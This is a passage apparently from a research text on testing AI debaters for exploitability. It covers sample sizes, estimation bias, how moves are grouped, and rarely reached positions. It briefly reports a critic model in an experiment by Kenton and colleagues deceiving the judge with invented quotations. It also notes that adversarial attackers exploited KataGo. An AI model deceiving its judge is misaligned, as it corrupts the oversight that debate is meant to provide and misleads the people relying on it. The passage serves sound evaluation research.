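A developer can test a debater more thoroughly than anyone can test a tennis player, because software can return to exactly the same position as often as necessary. Suppose a debater should challenge claim A half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a departure of five percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^{2}\approx 780$$

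runs. Detecting a one-point departure takes about 19,600. For comparison, Walker and Wooders had an average of 76 serves per situation, enough to reliably detect a departure of about 16 points from an even split.

All 780 runs should start from the same question and transcript. One run on each of 780 questions would measure only the average across questions, which can look random even when the choice on every question is predictable. Runs with fresh random seeds and no shared memory are automatically independent. The independence test is useful when a debater makes several similar choices within one debate or can see its earlier debates.

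Estimating exploitability from the frequencies introduces a bias. Suppose an honest prover plays the three-line game perfectly 300 times. By chance, the line it omits most often will be missing about 108 times on average instead of 100. An opponent who hid every falsehood in that line would seem to gain nearly three percentage points, even though the prover has no weakness. Foster's method of splitting the replies in half removes this bias.

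Before counting moves, the developer has to decide which texts amount to the same move. If every wording counts separately, hardly any move occurs twice, but categories that are too broad can conceal a serious weakness. Walker and Wooders merge O'Neill's three number cards into one category, which is reasonable because the rules treat them alike. However, this merge would hide the weakness of a first player who picks the joker 40% of the time and the ace 60% of the time. This player has the right joker frequency but loses every round to an opponent who always picks the ace.

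A natural first step in testing a debater is to group its challenges by the claim they dispute. Wording can still matter if it reveals a later move. For example, a debater might challenge claims A and B equally often overall, but always open politely before challenging A and never before challenging B. An opponent who noticed this could predict the challenge. The developer can detect the pattern by repeatedly restarting the debate from just after the opening statement, because the debater would challenge the same claim every time after a given opening.

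A game can have several equilibria, as Kuhn poker does, so a departure from one of them need not be a mistake. But checking each decision separately against the range of equilibria can miss mistakes. In some equilibria of Kuhn poker, the first player bets a third of its jacks, and in another it never bets a king. A player who did both would reveal a jack with every bet. The developer should therefore estimate all the frequencies together and calculate the best reply to the whole strategy.

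A trained attacker does this without a list of equilibria or categories, but it may win by deceiving the judge, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did with invented quotations. If no defense against such a trick exists, the trick lowers the value of the game, and losing to it is not the debater's fault. The debater could then reach zero exploitability only by using the trick itself when it plays the critic, so a low score on this test is not evidence that a debater is honest.

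Rarely reached positions are the hardest to cover. If a position comes up once in 10,000 debates, it takes 7.8 million debates of ordinary play to observe it 780 times. The developer can instead start debates from that position, but must identify it first. Some rare positions are harmless because they arise only after moves the debater never makes. The dangerous ones are those an opponent can bring about on purpose, as KataGo's attackers did. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a policy plays badly, without training an attacker. Even at a known position, 780 runs have a 46% chance of missing a blunder the debater makes once in 1,000 runs.
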